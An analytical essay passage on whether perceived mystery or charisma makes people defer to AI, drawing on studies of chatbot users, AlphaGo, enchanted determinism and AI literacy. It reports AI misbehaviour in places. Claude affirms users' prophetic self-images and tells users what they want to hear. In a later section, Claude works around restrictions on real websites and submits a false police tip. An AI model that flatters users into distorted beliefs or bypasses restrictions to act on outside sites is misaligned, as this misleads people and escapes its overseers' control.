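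Ames also attributes the laptop's appeal to flattery. Many developers remembered teaching themselves to program as children, bored by school and free to tinker, and the project promised that childhood to everyone. When Ames asked about these memories, the developers turned out to have had plenty of help, often including a father who was a programmer or engineer. The laptop confirmed what they already believed, whereas Weber saw charisma as a revolutionary force that breaks with custom. Flattery also gives people a reason not to check that has little to do with mystery, because few people look for evidence against a flattering story about their own childhood.

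Radio had gone through something similar. In the 1920s, according to the historians Ames cites, commentators compared radio to magic and expected it to educate the masses and stop politicians from inflaming mobs. By the 1930s those hopes had mostly faded. Ames draws on communication scholar Vincent Mosco's argument that technologies have their greatest effect after they become mundane. If AI follows the same course, mystery would matter most while people are deciding whether to adopt it, and much less once they use it every day.

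### The makers' charisma and the machine's

The laptop had charismatic salesmen. Nicholas Negroponte, the public face of the project, threw laptops across stages to show how tough they were, and called the project "probably the only hope" when discussing how to end poverty and create peace. His colleague Seymour Papert had spent his career on computers for children and was revered in education. Ames thinks both men used their own charisma to build up the laptop's, but insists the machine also had its own appeal, which came from features like the imaginary crank.

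In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen make a similar case about the owners of AI companies. They place AI in what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology", a long tradition of expecting machines to deliver something like salvation. They argue that talking about technology this way helps "the barons of digital capitalism" strengthen their position by making their power look eternal. On this view, as in Gell's account of Bernini and Louis XIV, an amazing object gives its owner authority, as a miracle does for a prophet.

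Investors, journalists and perhaps ministers meet the founders of AI companies or at least listen to them, so it seems plausible that they defer to a system because of its makers. This is less plausible for a person asking a chatbot about a rash, who may not know who runs the company. Scott and Klassen interpret what prominent people say about AI, which can't establish what that person is thinking. An experimenter could test whether users defer to the makers by giving people identical answers under the names of different companies. Users who do should defer less when the company is obscure or disgraced, while the name should make little difference to users who are impressed by the system itself.

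AI also differs from the laptop in that it often works. Campolo and Crawford stress that enchanted determinism operates when AI systems succeed, at least by their engineers' narrow criteria, so it goes beyond the usual hype that covers up a technology's failings. But the more often a system succeeds, the less we need charisma to explain why people believe in it.

### Telling charisma from trust in a record

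The rival explanation is that people defer to AI because it has usually been right, just as they defer to a good accountant whose methods they also cannot follow. On this view, the question is whether the AI's record justifies their trust, and their sense of mystery is irrelevant.

Both explanations predict that users will defer to the system while it works well, so only users' responses to failure can distinguish them. A single failure is too little evidence. Suppose a user has checked 100 answers and found 90 of them right. If she estimates the system's reliability from that share, one more wrong answer lowers her estimate from 90% to 89.1% (90 out of 101). She would be sensible to carry on as before, but an observer who saw her do so might wrongly take her for a devotee.

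Now suppose only 40 of the next 100 answers are right. Her estimate over all 200 should fall to 65%, and further if she gives more weight to recent answers. Someone who trusts the record would now be checking much more or would have switched to a better system. Someone influenced by charisma, as Ames describes it, would stay loyal and find excuses. On Weber's account, followers would stay loyal for a while and then lose trust in the leader altogether, because once they decide the gift has gone, they have no reason to believe anything else the leader tells them.

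It also helps to check which subjects users stop trusting the system on after it makes errors. If the errors were all about tax, a user who relies on the system's track record should stop asking it about tax but keep asking about French verbs. A user who believed it had general, superhuman insight has reason to doubt it on every subject, because the errors show that its insight was never general.

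These predictions are imperfect tests of charisma. In some experiments, people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err even though it still outperforms them, so a sharp loss of trust does not prove that they saw it as charismatic. Making excuses for a system's errors does not prove devotion either, because some of those excuses are accurate.

A more serious difficulty is that many users have never checked the system's answers, so they have no record to judge it by. A user who accepts 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and notices only the two obvious errors will believe that the system is right 98% of the time. She doesn't find the system mysterious and is trying to judge it by results, but she still trusts it far too much. Trust based on a record can therefore fail as badly as trust based on charisma, and a researcher who wanted to separate the two would first have to make sure that users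 found out when the system was wrong.

### Users who call a chatbot "Master"

Some people address chatbots much as disciples address a leader. The best evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper studied disempowerment, which it defined as forming false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these results.

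Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on four-step scales (none, mild, moderate or severe). Software then grouped similar conversations, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases rather than users' exact words. When Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with a human rater, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of the human's. That is a lenient standard, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every rating except "severe".

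One of the scales measured "authority projection", which means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Telling the AI "you're the expert on this" counts as mild, and "you know better than me" counts as moderate. In severe cases, the user treats the AI as a sovereign or divine authority, as in "I submit to your wisdom completely". The mild level is ordinary trust in expertise, and only the severe level looks much like Weber's charisma.

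According to Anthropic, mild authority projection appeared in about 1 in 175 conversations, moderate in about 1 in 8,500, and severe in about 1 in 3,900. It is strange that moderate cases were rarer than severe ones. A possible reason is that a title such as "Master" was enough for a conversation to be rated severe.

Sharma and colleagues sorted the 539 moderate and severe cases, about 1 in 2,800 of all the conversations, by the role that the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the second-largest group, which should have been excluded, users made the AI call *them* "Master". Users who treated the AI as their owner or master came third, and fewer treated it as divine or as a parent or partner. Some of the severe cases involved role-play, and in others the evidence included lines like "Problem solved, my master" inside computer code. So the published rate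 probably overstates how often users sincerely submit to a chatbot. But it could also be too low, since people can revere a system without saying so. The rate also counts conversations rather than users, so it would count a devoted user again on each return.

Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those with more authority projection more often contained signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Of the four factors examined, authority projection and emotional attachment had the strongest associations with these signs. This fits the idea that believing in an exceptional authority weakens scrutiny. But the same model rated both authority projection and signs of disempowerment from the same transcript, so a user's submissive language could have influenced both ratings. People in crisis may also be more likely both to look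 for a master and to make choices they regret.

Users who addressed the AI in strongly submissive language had not always stopped thinking. In one group of moderate cases, users told the AI things like "your decisions are ORDERS", but many still reasoned for themselves, and some occasionally objected to its advice or corrected its errors. So what people call a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they check it.

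The study also contains some evidence on how users respond to failure. One summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages, for example to a partner or relative, that the AI had drafted or coached. Many soon regretted it. Another describes about 50 cases in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality. Many of these users appeared to act on their beliefs, with consequences that included lost money and damaged relationships, but most went on believing.

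The users in the second group who kept believing did not think that anything had failed, so their belief does not prove that charisma survived failure, as the laptop's did. A message that wrecks a relationship, by contrast, is hard to mistake for a success. The difference between the groups may show only that people withdraw their trust when they can see the damage and trace it to the advice. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not have identified a user who lost faith and never came back.

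A few of the summaries describe openly spiritual beliefs. Some users presented themselves as prophets or divine beings, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others believed they were awakening a consciousness in the AI and gave themselves titles such as "Keeper". In milder cases, people asked the AI to interpret their dreams and tarot cards. Some of these people said they had no spiritual director or had risen above their teachers, though they still sometimes prayed or went to church. These cases show that such beliefs occur, but not how common they are.

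Some people who believed they had a cosmic mission cited agreement from other companies' chatbots as further evidence, though those chatbots may have been just as ready to agree with them. In many of these conversations, the user, more than the AI, was seen as having exceptional powers, and Claude's role was closer to that of a disciple confirming a prophet's calling.

### Does thinking about God make people accept AI?

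In eight experiments reported in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023), thinking about God seemed to make people more willing to take AI's advice on choices ranging from films to financial products and dental treatments. This might happen if people defer to AI because it seems godlike, but Karataş and Cutright explained it differently. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, which makes advice from other people less appealing. They also tested whether AI benefited from being mysterious in the way God is, and found no support for it.

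The main effect then failed to replicate. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) closely repeated the five online experiments. The first four correlations quoted in FORRT's atlas of replications, a database of attempts to repeat published studies, are 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 means the reminder of God accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in people's reliance on AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot identify why the results differed.

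Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already think of AI. Both suggestions are reasonable, since an instruction can't affect people who ignore it, and attitudes to AI may have shifted a good deal between the two sets of experiments. But looking only at people who followed the instruction could bias the results, because those who willingly write about God are probably more religious than those who skip the task, and religious people may differ in how they use AI anyway. A new experiment that specified these conditions in advance would be more convincing.

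Another claim about reminders of God had already failed to replicate. Nine studies had reported that such reminders encourage people to take risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 participants, that did not find the effect. For now, the God experiments are weak evidence that religious feeling affects reliance on AI, and they are not evidence that mystery affects it.

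Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in March and September 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. This might have surprised religious leaders, because Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for what might connect the two. The strongest link was a general habit of asking for moral advice. Religious participants consulted other people more often, even when the researchers excluded religious sources, and participants who consulted more people also consulted chatbots more. In the statistical model, this habit accounted for roughly 70% of the association in the first study and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in each. Only the second study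 measured the tendency to see AI as humanlike and general deference to authority, which one might expect to matter if people were treating AI as a kind of god. Neither made a significant separate contribution.

Even the role of perceived authority is uncertain. In the second study, religious people's higher ratings of chatbots as authorities were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. The surveys also measured attitudes only once, so they cannot show which attitude came first. And a person who asks a chatbot, a sister and a neighbour about the same dilemma may be scrutinising the chatbot rather well, since she can compare its answer with theirs.

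An earlier experiment with 1,400 participants, reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, suggests that AI can also compete with religion. People who had just read about advances in AI expressed less religious conviction than people who had read about other scientific advances. The researchers wondered whether people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature, but they did not ask this directly because the question might prompt the answer. They instead asked how closely people associated AI with discovering and applying those laws, and acknowledged that this is not the same thing. The findings are at most indirect evidence about whether people would check an AI's answers.

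### The guru effect and clear writing

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that obscurity can increase a speaker's authority. Readers of revered intellectuals, he wrote, too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Normally we expect a speaker to reward our effort, and we lose patience when the words make no sense. But if we already trust the speaker, we may take the difficulty as a sign of depth and work harder to find a meaning. Any meaning we find then seems to confirm that the speaker was worth the effort. The effect can escalate in a group of admirers, since each member takes the others' devotion as further evidence.

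Chatbots seem a poor fit for Sperber's theory of the guru effect, which is about obscure statements, because they usually write clearly. A user who asks why the sky is blue gets an answer with very little to puzzle over, even though the process that produced it is obscure. That process could arguably invite the same respect, but the mechanism would have to be different, because the guru effect depends on interpretive work that readers don't do when they understand a text at once.

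The Claude conversations support this. When Sharma and colleagues looked at how the AI might be distorting users' picture of reality, the most common way was by agreeing with what users already believed. The next was false precision, which means giving specific answers about things nobody could know, such as what an absent person is thinking. Tarot and other kinds of divination were less common. Most of these users were getting definite statements they wanted to hear, rather than obscure ones they had to interpret.

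The guru effect might still apply to some conversations with AI systems. A mystical conversation about cosmic missions can be as vague as any guru's lecture, and the user may supply much of the meaning. The effect might also apply to specialist answers, because a paragraph that is clear to a chemist may be opaque to everyone else. A reader who already thinks the system is brilliant could take their own confusion as a sign of its intelligence. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same claim in plain and in difficult language, and telling half of them that it came from a source they trust. Sperber's theory implies that difficult language should make the claim seem deeper only to people who trust the source.

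Asking a guru to state a claim in plain words may reveal that there was no claim. The same request won't expose a court case that a chatbot has invented, because the false answer is already in plain words, so a careful user has to look up the case.

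## Who makes AI seem mysterious, and does mystery shield them from blame?

Users usually get the idea that AI is mysterious at least partly from other people. Engineers compare it to alchemy, journalists describe its flashes of genius, and companies use images of wands and sparkles to present it. Some scholars argue that this portrayal protects the people who build and sell AI, because it is hard to blame anyone for something that nobody can explain. If they are right, mystery could discourage courts, regulators and the public from questioning the makers, as well as affecting whether users check AI's answers.

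### Enchanted determinism as an argument

Campolo and Crawford base their account of enchanted determinism on an argument with four steps:

1. Developers and commentators describe a deep learning system as extremely accurate, often more accurate than people.
2. They also say that nobody can explain how it produces its results.
3. The accuracy gives people a reason to act on the results, while the lack of an explanation leaves them with nothing to dispute.
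4. The system therefore ends up beyond questioning, and if it does harm, its makers can ask, "how could we have known?"

The claims that a system is inexplicable and that it is accurate protect it better together than alone. Customers would soon abandon an inexplicable system that kept making mistakes, and outsiders could inspect an accurate one whose workings were open. Campolo and Crawford worry most about systems that classify people, for example by predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime while on bail. People usually need to know the reason for a decision to contest it. A defendant who learns only that the program gave a high score, and that its scores are usually right, has no specific statement to challenge.

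The first two steps have good support. Campolo and Crawford quote the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2012 that successful applications require a good deal of "black art". They also quote researchers who praise the performance of neural networks in their papers and then concede that theory has not caught up. But quotations from engineers cannot establish the third step, which concerns how listeners react to such talk, or the fourth, which concerns whom they blame.

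The third step also doesn't follow automatically from the first two. A judge who hears that nobody can explain a score might refuse to use it. If the law requires lenders to give reasons for turning people down, a lender who says nobody knows the reason has admitted to breaking the law. The lack of an explanation protects makers mainly where the people affected have no right to one, or where whoever is in charge cares only about accuracy.

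Critics also use magical language to attack AI. In 1961 the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists trying to make gold, to deflate their confidence. In 2018 two Google researchers made similar complaints. François Chollet criticised "folklore and magic spells" in how engineers adjusted their algorithms, and Ali Rahimi called the field alchemy because nobody understood why certain models worked. Campolo and Crawford count critics among the people who spread the language of enchantment, but Chollet and Rahimi were asking for more scrutiny. References to magic are therefore weak evidence that the speakers want people to stop asking questions.

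### AlphaGo's move 37

Campolo and Crawford's first main case is the March 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, and Lee Sedol. *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016) describes how tens of millions of people watched online as AlphaGo beat Lee, the world's best Go player, by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished people who knew Go well. A Wired reporter called it beautiful and wrote that no human would have made it, and Lee said he was "speechless".

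Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was only doing mathematical optimisation, and they describe it as analysing "every possible move". But Go has far too many possible continuations for AlphaGo to analyse them all. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that the designers instead used two neural networks. A policy network cut down the number of moves to consider, and a value network estimated how likely a position was to lead to a win. Anyone can follow this design in outline, but the outline does not explain why the networks favoured one particular point on the board. People who say that nobody can explain an AI system often fail to separate how it was designed from why it made a particular choice, which makes even the design sound secret.

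Observers also used mystical language about Lee. His 78th move in the fourth game gave him his only victory of the match, and people quickly named it the Touch of God. Taylor called it "a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition". Spectators could evidently find a move beyond explanation even when a human played it.

Retellings also exaggerated the story of move 37. *Interfacing AlphaGo* (Sormani, 2023) examines how the move came to look like a sign of superhuman intelligence. According to Minocher (2024), Sormani's analysis corrects an error by other scholars: Lee stepped out for a cigarette before AlphaGo played the move, so he can't have left because it shocked him.

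One of the clearest examples of enchanted determinism came from the journal *Nature* rather than from a company selling AI. In January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui but before it played Lee, a *Nature* editorial declared, "The machine becomes an oracle; its pronouncements have to be believed." In a longer extract published in Reason, the editorial contrasts AlphaGo with a conventional computer that tells an engineer where to put a rivet on an aircraft wing. It argues that the engineer can examine the conventional computer's assumptions, but that intuitive machines "will demand faith".

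Go players did not help make AlphaGo seem mysterious. Minocher studied the newsletters of the American Go Association and 837 posts about AlphaGo on an online forum. Before the match with Lee, many players doubted that the program could win, because Fan Hui, whom it had already beaten, was a much weaker player than Lee. Several also pointed out that even a program that beat everybody would not have found the perfect way to play. The Korean Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) gave AlphaGo its highest rank only after the program beat Lee, and by then professionals had published many commentaries on AlphaGo's games.

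Some players went further and rebuilt the system. DeepMind never released the numbers that made up AlphaGo's networks, so in 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto set out to reproduce a later version. He calculated that the training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked other people to lend their computers. Fifty-nine people contributed code to Leela Zero, which anyone could use to analyse a position.

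Shin and colleagues (2021), whom Minocher cites, analysed 1.3 million moves by professionals, comparing South Korean players who had access to Go programs with others who lacked it because they were doing military service. Seeing AlphaGo's moves did not improve the decisions of players with access, but they improved once open-source programs let them see the reasoning behind the moves. Part of AlphaGo's mystery was therefore ordinary secrecy, which DeepMind could have reduced by releasing the program.

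Continued scrutiny also revealed a flaw that the programs' winning records had hidden. In 2023, researchers found that a leading Go program lost to tactics that even human amateurs could counter.

Go players are unusual users because they have years of training, they enjoy analysing moves, and every game ends with a clear result. Minocher's sources also over-represent people keen enough to post on a forum or read a newsletter. But the case shows that people can describe a system as inexplicable and superhuman and still examine it closely.

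### Sexual orientation from photographs

Campolo and Crawford's second case is closer to their real concern, because it involves a program that classifies people. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested whether a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The photographs came from an American dating website whose users had stated their orientation. Online workers cleaned the collection and checked each person's sex and race, and the study included only white faces. The network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used these to classify the person's orientation.

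According to Campolo and Crawford, the program was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Human judges, whom the researchers recruited from the same online marketplace as the cleaners, scored 61% and 54%.

The comparison suggests that the program used information in these photographs that these judges missed, but it doesn't reveal what that information was. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might influence both the face and sexual orientation, and described their results as consistent with that theory. Campolo and Crawford object that consistency with a theory is much weaker than evidence of a biological mechanism. They add that a paper Wang and Kosinski repeatedly cited found "no clear evidence of a specific determinant of homosexuality".

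The program may have picked up something more ordinary, such as hairstyles, lighting or camera angles, because people choose and pose for dating photographs to attract a partner. Campolo and Crawford note that image programs often rely on irrelevant patterns, such as the background. They also describe a well-known experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a program then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. A program can score well on its test pictures without relying on the features that a person would use.

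An accuracy of 81% also sounds more useful than it is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 men are gay, and the program is right about 81% of both gay and heterosexual men. It will correctly identify 81 gay men but also label 171 of the 900 heterosexual men as gay, so about two-thirds of the men it labels gay will be heterosexual. Someone who called every man heterosexual without looking at the photographs would be right 90% of the time, though they would identify no gay men. The program could still do harm, because police in a country where homosexuality is illegal could arrest men because of its labels.

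The case supports Campolo and Crawford on one point. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Here, a high score and an unknown mechanism together led to a claim that goes well beyond the data. Hong (2024), in *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, makes a related point about programs that predict human behaviour. A single accuracy figure reduces the matter to whether the program beats the average human, and doing so then seems to prove that the program is legitimate, even if nobody should be making the prediction at all.

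Wang and Kosinski's study is much weaker evidence that enchantment prevents questioning. They said they published it to warn policymakers and gay communities about a danger they might already face, and they described their methods in enough detail for Campolo and Crawford to criticise them. A government that secretly bought a similar program would be far harder to challenge because of the secrecy, whether or not anyone was in awe of the program.

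### Companies as conjurors

Campolo and Crawford find the language of magic among experts, critics and the public. Nagy and Neff (2024), in *Conjuring algorithms*, put more of the responsibility on the technology industry. Their phrase "conjuration of algorithms" refers to the industry's use of magical language to shape how people see its products. They apply the principles of stage magic, drawn from its history in Western Europe and North America, to OpenAI's discussion of ChatGPT, and argue that technology leaders present algorithms as magical entities. The resulting stories are vivid, overly positive and deterministic, which makes it harder for critics to draw attention to the harm algorithms do.

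The comparison with a conjuror fits how companies sell AI better than how they build it. A conjuror knows how the trick works. An AI company likewise knows things it may prefer not to discuss, such as where its training data came from and how much it paid the people who labelled it. But the company doesn't fully know why a language model produced one sentence rather than another, so it couldn't disclose the full explanation even if it wanted to.

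Nagy and Neff call for "discourses of reality instead of magic", but these may achieve less than they hope. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes the Fox Sisters, nineteenth-century mediums who claimed to communicate with spirits through knocking sounds. One sister admitted that she made the noises by cracking her joints, but Spiritualism remained about as popular as before. She later retracted her confession because the performances were her only income.

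Companies also influence how people first meet their products. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, argue that AI firms depend on staged launches and demonstrations, which let people play with a system but give them no say in its development. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called these technologies "impressive but not robust" and said that people are amazed by the first demonstration but see the weaknesses after a hundred uses. This was surprisingly frank for someone these critics might expect to protect the illusion. His remark also suggests that mystique should fade with use, at least for people who notice the errors.

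Designers can also make AI seem mysterious. Making Science Public's *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic* (2026) discusses research by Maria Luce Lupetti and Dave Murray-Rust, who analysed 52 student design projects at TU Delft in the Netherlands. Most of the projects made AI seem more enchanting. Students who presented it as a supernatural being tended to engage less with the technology and relied on storytelling or on "Wizard of Oz" methods, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. Enchantment may have distracted these students from how AI works, or students who found the technology difficult may have chosen a supernatural story because it required less building. The finding is about people who design with AI, not people who use what they design.

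Hong gives companies a more calculating role. Hong's term "strategic misrecognition" refers to confusing output with process, where people see humanlike writing and conclude that something humanlike must have produced it. People did this in 1966 with ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine did it in 2022, when he announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA must be sentient. Hong doesn't regard this as stupidity and draws on Gell's later work, which holds that people routinely attribute agency to objects that affect them.

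In Hong's view, the confusion becomes strategic when technology leaders profit from it. A public argument about whether a machine is sentient helps persuade investors and politicians that AI matters more than anything else, while duller questions get less attention, such as whether a program should be predicting who will commit a crime at all. Hong thinks the claim that AI is "unexplainable" even to its creators adds to the effect, because the mystique supports both utopian and apocalyptic predictions.

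This argument doesn't distinguish between benefiting from a confusion and causing it. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wanted to show how little intelligence a program needed to simulate a conversation, but people misread it anyway. Google fired Lemoine, which suggests it wasn't trying to promote his claim, although Hong points out that the dismissal brought the story even more attention. Hong's low opinion of what AI can do is also outdated, because systems have become far more capable since 2024, and whether the software they write runs doesn't depend on what people believe about AI.

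Hong also mentions a case where attributing agency to software works against its makers. When it is unclear who made a harmful decision, blaming "the algorithm" for bias can be an effective way to start demanding an answer. The algorithm can't pay compensation, but journalists and lawyers learn from the accusation where to look.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The name "artificial intelligence" may itself make the technology sound mysterious. John McCarthy chose it when he proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which people now treat as the field's founding event. Hong writes that McCarthy and his colleagues wanted a name broad enough to attract funding and prestige, and that Claude Shannon, a co-organiser, at first objected to the word "intelligence" as loaded and undefined. Military funding followed, and researchers in the older field of cybernetics complained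 of a "con trick". McCarthy also wanted to avoid making Norbert Wiener, who had coined "cybernetics", the new field's guru. This history shows academics competing for money and status rather than planning to stop users from asking questions.

Bender (2026) points out that the term "AI" still has no precise definition and covers technologies with little in common, including programs that predict protein shapes, transcribe speech, recommend films and match photographs of the same person. This vagueness could lead people to scrutinize one product less because another has succeeded. Someone who hears that "AI" has solved a hard problem in biology may trust an "AI" that screens job applicants, though the two programs may share almost nothing.

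An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the order did not change the legal definition. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people in almost every respect, but under the order an agency could call its existing software for sorting forms "Super Intelligence" without improving it.

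Evidence about why people chose a name cannot show how the name affects users. Hong's history, for example, does not measure whether people check a program less when it has an impressive label. An experiment could test this by giving three groups of caseworkers the same program, with the same errors, labelled "computer program", "artificial intelligence" or "Super Intelligence", and counting the errors each group caught. The grandest name might lead caseworkers to defer to the program, or it might invite mockery, which could prompt them to look for mistakes.

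### Developers who admit they don't know

Much of the opacity that these critics describe is real. A company that claimed to understand its models fully would be misleading people, so at least some talk of mystery is honest. Admitting this opacity can also lead to more scrutiny. Dario Amodei admitted in 2025 how little developers understood their models as part of an argument for more research to explain them.

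AI specialists also have mixed feelings about mystery. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification: The ambivalence of magic among AI technologists* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes computer scientists and engineers who have built models so opaque that experimenting on them is often the only way to study how they work. For these specialists, opacity is a reason to run tests, which is close to the opposite of *Nature*'s faith in an oracle. Most users lack the time and equipment to run such tests.

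Admitting ignorance is also a risky way to avoid blame. In common-law countries, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, even if nobody understands how tigers behave. Similarly, a company that has publicly said it cannot predict its model's behaviour may find it harder to claim that it couldn't have known the model would do something surprising, because it knew that surprises were likely.

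In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

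In one of these cases, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. As Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They were judging how well the company had monitored its model and how quickly it had told them, which outsiders can do without understanding how the model works.

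One incident can't settle whether mystery usually protects companies, and a false tip that did little damage is easy to admit. But the incident suggests that useful admissions are more specific than the kind Hong distrusts. If a company reports that a particular model did a particular thing on a particular website, the website's owner can check its records and complain. A general statement that nobody understands AI gives outsiders nothing to investigate, and it may make the product sound more impressive.

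Campolo and Crawford would probably answer that such reports come too late. They say this about methods for explaining a model's decisions, which are often applied only after somebody has recognised the harm. They also ask who can understand the explanation, since one that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a person who has lost her benefits. Both points are good reasons to check a system before it goes into use, but they don't show that describing the system as mysterious reduced the blame.

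### Courts, regulators and the public

Legal scholars Thomasen and Kellen (2025) argue in *Smoke & Mirrors* that magical descriptions of AI help companies avoid legal and moral responsibility by making violent outcomes look uncontrollable and inevitable. But they also note that an association with magic has often brought punishment instead of protection, because authorities throughout modern history have accused people of magic to justify repressing them and taking their land. They argue that in both cases talk of magic hides what powerful people are doing. By that account, an association with magic has no fixed effect on blame, and a small firm without powerful allies might gain nothing from calling its product magical.

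To show that mystique has protected companies in court, a researcher would need cases in which judges or juries went easier on a defendant because they found its system mysterious. Lost claims alone are not enough, because people who sue over software may lose for other reasons, such as being unable to prove that the program caused the harm or having signed a contract that shifted the risk on to them. Opacity makes proof harder even when no one in court finds the program mysterious. A legislator who wanted to help these claimants should therefore focus more on who has to produce the records than on whether companies call their systems "magic".

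The argument about regulators is similar. McKelvey and colleagues identify four common ways of presenting AI to the public: hype, scandal, inevitability and silence. Presenting AI as inevitable could well weaken oversight, because regulating something nobody can stop seems pointless. But a technology can seem inevitable without seeming mysterious, as railways once did. Scandal puts regulators under pressure to act, although McKelvey and colleagues think it often distracts people without giving them any real influence.

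Campolo and Crawford have therefore shown that people talk about AI in a way that could shield its makers, but not that courts, regulators or the public treat the makers more gently as a result. The claim about the public would be the easiest to test. An experimenter could tell people about a program that wrongly cut off a family's benefits, describing it to some as brilliant but beyond explanation and to others as ordinary software with a fault, and ask whom they blamed and whether they wanted an inquiry. Enchanted determinism predicts that the first group would blame the makers less, but that group might easily blame them more, for letting a program they did not understand control a family's income.

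## Are people who know less about AI more willing to use it?

Most people expect those who know a lot about AI to be its keenest users. Tully, Longoni and Appel polled 432 people in four groups for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), and 64% to 74% of each group predicted this. When they asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

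In seven studies by the same researchers, however, people who scored lower on tests of AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni said the researchers had written the first test for a different project and compared scores with AI adoption only as a sanity check. When the relationship came out negative, they assumed they had made a mistake and reran the study several times.

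Their explanation is that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe. If this is right, perceived mystery affects at least whether people choose to use AI.

### What the literacy tests measure

Tully and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests, one with 25 questions they wrote themselves and one with 17 that two chatbots drafted. The questions cover topics such as which products use AI (a basic calculator doesn't) and what training data is for. A few are about privacy law or payment-card standards.

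Some of the test questions come close to asking for opinions. One in the longer test asks how algorithmic decisions are best explained, and people lose a mark for answering that complex code cannot be explained. In the shorter test, people lose a mark for saying that AI typically excels at creativity or emotional understanding instead of pattern recognition. Someone who finds AI mysterious or humanlike is therefore at a slight disadvantage, which would by itself create a small link between low scores and a sense of magic. This can't explain the whole result, because low scores on the shorter test's technical questions also predicted greater receptivity when the researchers analysed those questions separately.

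### Seven studies

In Study 1, Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries using a 2021 index of AI talent, based on job titles, courses and programming activity, and a late-2021 Ipsos survey. The survey asked adults whether they agreed, for example, that AI products made their lives easier. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in countries with twice the talent score, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the index measures specialist skills and the survey polled the general public, who may know little about AI even in a country with many AI engineers. The survey also predates ChatGPT by a year.

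The other six studies tested individuals. The table shows their results converted into the change in receptivity associated with one standard deviation more literacy. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, which was two to five test questions in these studies.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | Intended use of a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.18 |
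| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.21 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1–7) | −0.46 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General attitudes to AI products (1–7) | −0.09 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.19 |
| 7, humanlike tasks | About half of 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks (1–7) | −0.35 |
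| 7, other tasks | The remaining consumers | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks (1–7) | +0.24 |

The direction is consistent until Study 7, even though the samples and measures vary a lot. But most of the differences are small. In Study 5, people one standard deviation above average in AI literacy scored less than a tenth of a point lower on a seven-point receptivity scale than people of average literacy.

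### Does magic carry the link?

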